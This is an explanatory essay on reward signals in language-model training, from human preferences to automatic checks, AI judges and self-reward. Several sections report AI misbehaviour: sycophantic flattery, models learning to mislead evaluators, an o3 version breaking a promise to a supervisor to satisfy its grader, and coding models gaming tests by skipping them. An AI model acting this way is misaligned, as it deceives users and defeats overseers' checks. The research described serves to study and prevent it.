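The best-studied example is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percentage points. When a user asked "Are you sure?" about a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and changed it.

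To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had a language model describe how the two answers differed in each of about 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had published. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Other things being equal, it raised an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points.

That is a slight preference, which few annotators would notice in themselves, but training can magnify it. If two answers are equally good and annotators prefer the agreeable one 56% of the time, the reward model learns a reward gap of $\ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24$. With a weak divergence penalty of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{2.4} \approx 11$. A model that started out giving each answer half the time would then give the agreeable one 92% of the time.

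Sharma and colleagues also wrote sycophantic and truthful replies to users who held common misconceptions. Both people and the reward model behind Claude 2 usually preferred a truthful reply that explained the error well. But annotators can't reward a correction if they don't know it is correct, and on the hardest misconceptions the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

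Sycophancy has sources other than human preferences. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so it must have learned some of that behavior from pretraining or demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy and not others. In the data that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, sycophancy had little influence on whether the reward model judged a comparison correctly, and compliance with the request mattered far more.

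On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

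The update had passed OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. The trial couldn't easily have caught the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had caused it. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good.

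Human grading is also part of the remedy. Internal documents that Cox obtained in 2026 show OpenAI's contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A contractor with written instructions and no stake in the conversation can mark down flattery that the user enjoyed. So what a model learns depends a great deal on who grades it, what they know and what they have been told to look for.

### Convincing without being right

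Errors that the grader can't detect are a harder problem than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise. Training rewards an answer with such an error just as much as a correct one, so the model may learn to produce errors that are difficult to find.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. The researchers knew the correct answers, but the human evaluators did not and had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the models' answers, although the models were not correct more often.

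The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 points on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with selected or invented evidence and sometimes with consistent but mistaken arguments. On the programming problems, its faulty programs more often passed the few tests evaluators ran, and its code was harder to read.

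Nobody asked the models to mislead anyone, and the experiment gives no reason to think they intended to. If evaluators approve 80% of well-argued wrong answers and 40% of clumsy ones, ordinary reinforcement makes the well-argued ones more common. Reinforcement improves correct answers too, but once a model has reached the limit of what it can solve, it can still gain approval by becoming more persuasive.

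With a time limit of an hour per answer, the evaluators would have caught more errors, and a company could pay for that, at least for some answers. But the same problem arises whenever a model's work is too long or too specialised for its graders to check properly. Human approval can therefore teach a model an ability only as far as the graders can tell better work from worse.

### Do models pursue the grade itself?

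Habits could explain all of these cases. A model may flatter users because flattery earned high scores in training, even if nothing in the model represents a score. But a capable model's training data includes a lot of text about how developers train AI, and the model might learn to predict what its grader will reward and do that. Such a model would behave well only as long as it predicted that good behaviour would earn the reward.

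The researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning need not produce a model that cares about reward. On this view, reward only sets the size and direction of each update, strengthening whatever computation led to it. The model never receives reward as something it can have or lose. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish may learn to approach rubbish and pick it up, but the training doesn't require it to care about the reward.

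Turner also argued that an intelligent system might deliberately avoid some rewards. A person can decline a drug they know would be intensely pleasant because addiction would change what they care about. Similarly, a system that already cares about something other than reward, and understands how training works, has a reason not to seize control of its own reward.

Turner's argument shows that reward doesn't have to become a model's goal, but it doesn't rule out that it could. Modern models often reason in writing before they answer. If a model writes "the tests probably check only the output format" and then scores well, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the answer. By Turner's own account, training strengthens the computations that lead to reward, and thinking about the grader can be one of them. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

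*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as a model's tendency to represent its grader and to act on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this tendency, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore measured it by changing the models' beliefs, so that the models believed the grader rewarded something different from what the developer wanted.

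They wrote large numbers of invented articles, papers and textbook passages about the preferences of graders and of some other party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of a model learned from documents in which graders favour list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the other party favours ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions:

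$$\text{gap} = P(\text{comprehensions} \mid \text{grader favours them}) - P(\text{comprehensions} \mid \text{other party favours them})$$

A model that acts only on habit should write the same code in both cases, so its gap should be near zero, while a model that follows the other party should have a negative gap. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a capable model might disbelieve odd claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test.

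They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between pairs of other parties changed much less, so the change was not just a general increase in obedience.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the figures for an honesty test in which a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

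| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

According to the documents in both columns, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the graders preferred. The late version therefore broke its promise most often when the documents said that its developer wanted honesty. In some cases, it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and followed the grader's preference.

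Two further checks support the method. The researchers trained each of several models to please a particular party, and the method correctly identified that party on short programming tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on their tasks. The gap was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, which fitted Redwood's impression of how thoroughly that model had learned to cheat.

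These results are hard to explain by fixed habits alone, so the more reassuring reading of Turner's argument looks doubtful for models with this much reinforcement learning. The results don't show whether the late version of o3 values reward for its own sake or treats the grader's approval as a means to something else, and the definition deliberately doesn't separate the two. The model might instead have learned a general habit of finding out what counts as success and doing that. In any of these cases, its honesty would depend on what it believed about its grader.

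These models had received no safety training, and users never had access to them. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no increase in reward-seeking. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right. If so, the effect depends on the scale or kind of training, and nobody yet knows at what point it appears.

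Researchers have begun to study the question mathematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to let researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified model to support one hypothesis of this kind, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

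Suppose a training run contains 10,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one task, a habit that suits that task can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they come from 1,000 tasks, each task's own habit is reinforced about ten times, while a strategy such as "work out what the grader checks, then do it" can be reinforced all 10,000 times.

But "work out what the user wants, then do it" is just as general a strategy as "work out what the grader rewards, then do it". Wherever graders reward what users want, the two earn the same score and training favours neither. They differ only on tasks where the grader is mistaken, and there the model that follows the grader scores higher. If the grader is wrong on 2% of tasks, those are the tasks that push the model towards reward-seeking. Fixing graders' mistakes therefore removes this advantage as well as particular bad habits. It wouldn't eliminate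 an existing tendency to follow the grader, since that tendency would still earn full marks.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a flaw in the grader is acceptable. A well-intentioned model is then at less of a disadvantage, because it can earn the reward without going against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues say this only partly works and can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. They recommend testing for reward-seeking throughout training, because a finished model that has learned to satisfy its graders may also pass the tests meant to expose it.

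## What can replace the human grader?

Developers have replaced human grades with scores based on automatic checks, other models' judgments, how well a model's own answers agree, and what users type after reading an answer. These signals save annotators a lot of work, but they all still depend on people, who set the problems, write the tests or principles, or wrote the text the judging model learned from.

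### Rewarding right answers

Many developers train on automatic checks with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts each problem $G$ times, and attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This number multiplies the update for every token in the attempt. If the model answers eight times and gets two right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the advantages are zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves in some attempts but not others.

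PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, which predicts the final score from a partly written answer. That prediction is hard for long reasoning, since the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second network would take up. But Lambert notes that GRPO often needs far more attempts per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

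In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested how much a model could learn from checks without demonstrations. It trained the base version of its V3 model by GRPO on problems in maths, coding, science and logic. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no fine-tuning on worked solutions and no preference training. DeepSeek used a short template to prompt the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and the reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to keeping to that format. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

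R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. It hadn't been fine-tuned on examples of this, but its pretraining data probably included some. DeepSeek says the base model's data included a lot of maths and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that this helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

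### Why DeepSeek put human data back

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same base model with more kinds of data. DeepSeek generated solutions with R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand of these examples before starting reinforcement learning.

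The table shows results for the model's later stages. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to open-ended requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, automatic checks only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after copying the rewritten solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
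| After copying about 800,000 broader examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1, with checks and preference rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The finished model, R1, scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The added data mostly made R1 more responsive and pleasant to use. For the same purpose, DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

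The preference rewards came from reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit them. For the same reason, DeepSeek had not used reward models for the reasoning tasks at all.

### What a check misses

The checks themselves contain a lot of human work. R1's training used 26,000 maths problems with reference answers, taken from exams and competitions, and 8,000 bugs from real software projects, with tests that a correct fix has to pass. Some programming contests keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate tests for those problems. DeepSeek then threw out tests that programmers' correct submissions failed, and selected tests that exposed incorrect ones.

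A check rewards any answer that passes, whether or not the model solved the problem properly. R1's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, and on a question with four options, a random guess earns full marks a quarter of the time. Bad reasoning that ends on the right letter also earns full marks. A program meant to sort any list can pass three known tests by storing their answers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a coding model that learned more general tricks during training. It ended the program before all the tests had run, and raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Hiding the tests makes it harder to pass with stored answers, but it doesn't help if the model can stop the tests from running.

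Many tasks have no reliable check. DeepSeek gives writing as an example. For such tasks, it had annotators help create examples for the model to copy, and it limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. It also left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't easily tell whether they were correct. If a proof is written in a formal language, though, a proof checker such as Lean can verify it in seconds, and persuasive wording can't make the checker accept a gap. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

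### Another model as the grader

When there is no answer key, a model can judge the answers. The best-known early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They started with a model trained to be helpful and gave it harmful requests. The model criticised its own answer according to a principle from a short written list, then rewrote the answer, and a model was trained to imitate the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same kind of principle. Its choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, much as annotators' choices are in RLHF. If the comparing model gives answer B an 80% chance of being better, this affects the reward model as if 80% of annotators had picked B.

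The method produced a model that crowd workers found less harmful than ones trained with human feedback alone, and it was more likely to explain its objection to a question than to avoid answering. But AI feedback replaced only the judgements about harm, and people still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two sources of feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), again using Reddit summaries. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the imitation-only model 71% of the time, and they preferred summaries from the model trained on human feedback to the imitation-only model's 73% of the time. When people compared summaries from the two feedback-trained models directly, they had no preference. On a test of harmless dialogue, the model trained on AI feedback gave a harmless reply 88% of the time, compared with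 76% for the model trained on human feedback.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a similar tie when they trained a Llama model to judge which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. The model agreed with the majority view of four people 65.2% of the time after training on GPT-4o's labels, and 65.5% after training on labels from one person per comparison. On TruthfulQA, which has correct answers, training on GPT-4o's labels gave 81.9% accuracy, and training on the correct labels gave 92.0%. A good model can therefore replace a single annotator, but its mistakes carry over to the model trained on its labels.

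R1's helpfulness rewards also came from AI feedback. DeepSeek's V3 model judged pairs of answers, with instructions to write its own answer first and then look for mistakes in the other two. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, because AI judges often favour an answer for its position. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers. Apart from what V3 had already learned from people, nearly all the human judgement came from a page of instructions.

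A judge can also share the weaknesses of the model it grades. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) review work on models that criticise and revise their own answers. They conclude that this method works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. If a model gets a date wrong because it never learned the right one, asking it to check the date won't help. Debate among several models has the same problem when they share biases.

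Judging is most reliable when it is much easier than answering. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right expression requires a search, while checking one takes only a little arithmetic. A small Qwen model graded its own solutions and trained on the grades. Around step 200, the grades became less accurate as the model exploited weaknesses in its checking, but their accuracy recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. A version that had already learned to follow instructions improved from above 60% to over 80%. With the untuned base model, the method worked with only one of two checking prompts.

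### Rubrics and the people who write them

An overall preference leaves the judge to decide what matters. In 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly gave judge models a rubric for each question, which is a list of criteria with weights. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Say a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit. A lawyer might give 4 points for the correct legal deadline, 3 for saying that the rules depend on where the tenant lives, 2 for suggesting a written request for an itemised list, and 1 for plain language. An answer that gets everything right except the deadline scores 0.6.

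In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train models on medical and science questions, and got better results than when the judge gave each answer one overall mark. Writing rubrics can take a lot of expertise. For OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians helped produce 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation.

Rubrics can be gamed too. An answer that touches on every criterion may score 1.0 even if it doesn't mention the deadline until the ninth paragraph, and a false statement doesn't lower the score if it's about something the lawyer didn't think to list.

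Writing rubrics and tasks has become a large part of the market for human expertise. Mercor, for example, paid its contractors roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. If they earned an average of $100 an hour (an invented figure), that would be about 4 million hours of work. A lawyer at $400 an hour who spends two hours on a question and its rubric costs $800. If a developer uses the rubric to score 160 attempts, that is $5 an attempt, and it can be reused for the next model. Unlike a preference comparison, a rubric doesn't go out of date as the model changes. It stays useful until the question becomes too easy for models or they learn to exploit the criteria.

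### Voting on the answer

A model can also produce an answer key by voting. In test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a problem 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the key. Attempts that match it score 1 and the rest score 0. The method trains the model on the test questions themselves, without using their correct answers.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 in this way, and Llama 3.1 8B improved from 4.6% to 10.0%. But the Qwen model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

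He and colleagues calculate how repeated voting changes the probabilities of a model's answers to a single problem. With a divergence penalty of weight $\beta$, the odds of the winning answer under the best policy after each vote are $e^{1/\beta}$ times what they were before. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of 40% and $\beta$ is 1. If training reached the best policy every time, that probability would rise to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three votes. Accuracy would more than double if that answer were right, but if it were wrong and the right answer started at 35%, the right answer would fall to 4%.

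This amplifies whatever the model already favoured. He and colleagues observed this when they trained a small Qwen model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confident answers. Its top answer changed from wrong to right, or the reverse, on only three problems. On the other 22, it became more confident in its first choice.

But a model trained on many problems can become more accurate than the majority vote of the model it started from, as Zuo and colleagues found. One reason is that the voting continues as the model improves. Another is that training on some problems affects how the model answers others. A model that He and colleagues trained on six problems where the favoured answer was mostly wrong still learned to solve two others.

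### Confidence as a reward

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, doesn't need an answer to vote on. Its reward is the model's confidence, averaged over the tokens it writes. For each token, the measure is how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary $V$:

$$-\frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_v\big)$$

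With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. These scores are the same whichever token is correct.

It worked surprisingly well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 7,500 maths problems, once with Intuitor and once with GRPO using the correct answers.

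| Test | Base model | GRPO with correct answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came close to GRPO in maths and beat it on code, which neither was trained on. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole solution instead of only the final answer.

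### When self-reward collapses

Longer training with Intuitor can make a model worse. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it on three models. All three improved and then declined, and in two of the runs accuracy on held-out maths problems fell to zero while the models' confidence kept rising.

He and colleagues found the same pattern with five kinds of self-reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Voting and Intuitor's measure failed more slowly. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training by voting on about 17,000 problems collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

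Training by vote was stable with 32 or 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more, although the number of steps was the same. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation using a simplified model. Each problem has its own parameter, and all the problems share another, which might stand for a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Each problem's own parameter gets only its share of the training, so with more problems the individual answers take longer to settle. Meanwhile, training on any problem also changes the shared parameter. If the answers stay unsettled for long enough, a small accidental bias in the shared parameter grows until every problem gets the same answer, which makes all the votes unanimous and the reward perfect.

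Ding calculates that the number of problems at which this happens is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the shared parameter's influence, so doubling the influence cuts the safe number to about a quarter. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse.

Taking more votes reduces only one of the two sources of error that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A small sample may, by chance, misrepresent how often the model gives each answer, and more attempts reduce this error. But the model's most common answer may also be wrong, and in general this can't be detected without outside supervision.

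The early gains aren't easy to interpret either. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the votes were wrong still improved on two maths competitions. Ding notes that even random rewards can help some base models. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything about the right answers from the votes.

Better methods can at least delay the decline. Lu and colleagues reward an answer only if the model is more confident in it than in most of its other attempts, comparing confidence at several levels, from each answer's surest tokens to its least sure. At the end of training, their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 39.2% on 12 maths and science tests, up from 24.0%. Training the model using GRPO with correct answers brought it to 36.1%. On a Llama model, training with correct answers still worked better, reaching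 27.6% against 26.2%. One of the Qwen models finished somewhat below its peak, so the method didn't prevent the decline entirely.

### Labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues use agreement between answers to different questions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that breaks no simple logical rule and in which the model can predict each label from all the others.

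For example, four claims might need to be labeled true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The logical rule that two opposite claims can't both be true leaves four possible sets of labels, including one in which honesty and cheating are the more harmless choices. The model can't easily predict that mixture from any single idea of harmlessness, but it can predict the set in which honesty and correct code are more harmless, because pretraining has taught it what "harmless" usually means. The search starts from a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps changes that improve the fit.

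Llama models trained on these labels did almost as well as those trained on correct labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% at judging maths solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA. At judging helpfulness and harmlessness, they scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for models trained on human labels. This last test measured agreement with the majority of four people, so the models predicted the majority's opinion better when trained on these labels than when trained on labels from individual people. They had presumably learned that opinion from human writing.

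Wen and colleagues then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The researchers used those labels to train a reward model, which they used to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two did equally well on average, though the first was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. This is the strongest evidence that a useful assistant doesn't need human comparisons, but the reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants, and it may have been trained on human judgements.

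The method did no better than chance when the researchers invented a user who prefers poems that mention the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better, and nothing in its training connects quality with the sun. People would still have to state any preference that isn't already prominent in the text. Wen and colleagues expect people to write the principles and check how the model interprets them.

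These methods can also pick up a prominent idea that isn't the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods, including one that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy, and found none that was reliable across the tests. On statements by politicians and others, most of the methods sorted claims by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Methods also did worse on maths when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

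*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes this kind of training as unsupervised on its own, but semi-supervised once pretraining is included. That seems right, because the method needs no annotators but still depends on millions of people having already written down what they consider true, helpful or harmful.

### Problems a model sets itself

Voting removes the need for an answer key, but the model still needs questions. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system from Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one model both writes the problems and solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. One part is then hidden, and the model has to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself.

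As a solver, the model earns a reward when the interpreter confirms its answer. As a setter, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved every time earns 0. This pushes the model towards setting problems at the edge of its ability, which are also the ones it can learn from with GRPO.

Two 7-billion-parameter models trained in this way gained about 11 and 15 percentage points on maths tests, although the training used only programs. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, because the interpreter's result doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. This protects the method from the kind of collapse that affects voting. People still chose the programming language and the kinds of problem, and wrote the code and text that the base models learned from. The method also can't extend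 to poems or advice, because an interpreter can't run them.

### What users type next

Chatbot users often respond to an answer without grading it, by pointing out an error, repeating an instruction or asking for a more formal version. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turn those replies into a training signal.

In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. The researchers show the same model the original question together with this complaint, and compute how likely it would now be to write each token of its first answer. If $o$ is the user's reply, token $y_t$ gets the advantage

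$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the comma after "yes" had a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.05 after the complaint, its advantage is $\ln(0.05/0.6) = -2.5$, so the model becomes less likely to continue after "yes". This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher, and the teacher differs only in having seen the user's reply. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

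The researchers took a fully trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it further on 14,000 real conversations that users had with OpenAI's older models, selecting conversations that contained signs of feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, and it did slightly better in maths, coding and general knowledge. The gains were smaller with randomly chosen conversations, and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The improvement came from users' replies. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to copy the chatbots' answers from the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score halved, from 37.9 to 18.9.

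The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with simulated users, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. Real users may be less consistent than simulated ones.

This replaces the paid annotator with an unpaid user, who has a real task and knows what they wanted. But the user has no grading instructions and is less detached than an annotator. A user's reply may push for flattery or for help with something harmful, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish such a reply from a reasonable correction. They suggest adding written principles to the prompt the model uses to interpret the reply. Users who get what they want may also leave without replying. Of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the filtered collection, about 6,000 ended after a single answer, and the method can't learn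 from those.

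## How much information does a reward carry?

A grader, whether a person, a program or another model, usually reduces a long answer to a single number. Turing pointed out in 1950 how little information this gives a pupil. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who could discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" only by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and who would probably be very sore by the time he had learned it.

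Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the poem has 250 words and each could be any of 1,024. Ten good questions, each ruling out half of the remaining words, identify one word, so the poem takes 2,500 questions and about 1,250 blows. A child who can only guess one word at a time needs about 512 guesses per word. A child who has to recite the whole poem before hearing a yes or no will in practice never get a yes. The number of yes-or-no rewards is therefore only an upper limit on the number of bits they carry, and a language model graded on complete answers faces much the same problem as the child who has to recite the whole poem.

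Turing's remedy was a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in some language. Rewards would teach the machine to obey the orders, and it would then need far fewer rewards to learn everything else. Developers of language models have reversed this order, teaching the model language first and using rewards later.

At a 2016 conference, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). By unsupervised learning he meant what is now usually called self-supervised learning. In *A Path to AI* (2017), he roughly estimated that reinforcement learning provides a few bits for some samples, supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and prediction millions of bits per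 sample. He was thinking of video, and he warned that the millions were "unreliable bits".

LeCun also quoted an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, so the brain has about 100,000 synapses to set for every second of experience. Only the senses supply data at close to that rate.

### Bits per token

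An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. Prediction loss measures the same quantity in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) uses this measure to compare pretraining with reinforcement learning. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, an untrained model can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token. Once the model knows how common each token is, the next token carries about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and the figure falls to about 3 bits.

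A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. The first DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem. An attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two uses a million tokens, according to a guess in one essay.

| What the model learns from | Most bits per token |
|---|---|
| Next token, untrained model | 16 |
| Next token, late in pretraining | 3 |
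| Grade on a 10,000-token answer | 0.0001 |
| Grade on a million-token attempt | 0.000001 |

The gap grows as developers train on longer tasks. A model that gets one pass-or-fail grade for a month-long project learns at most one bit from it.

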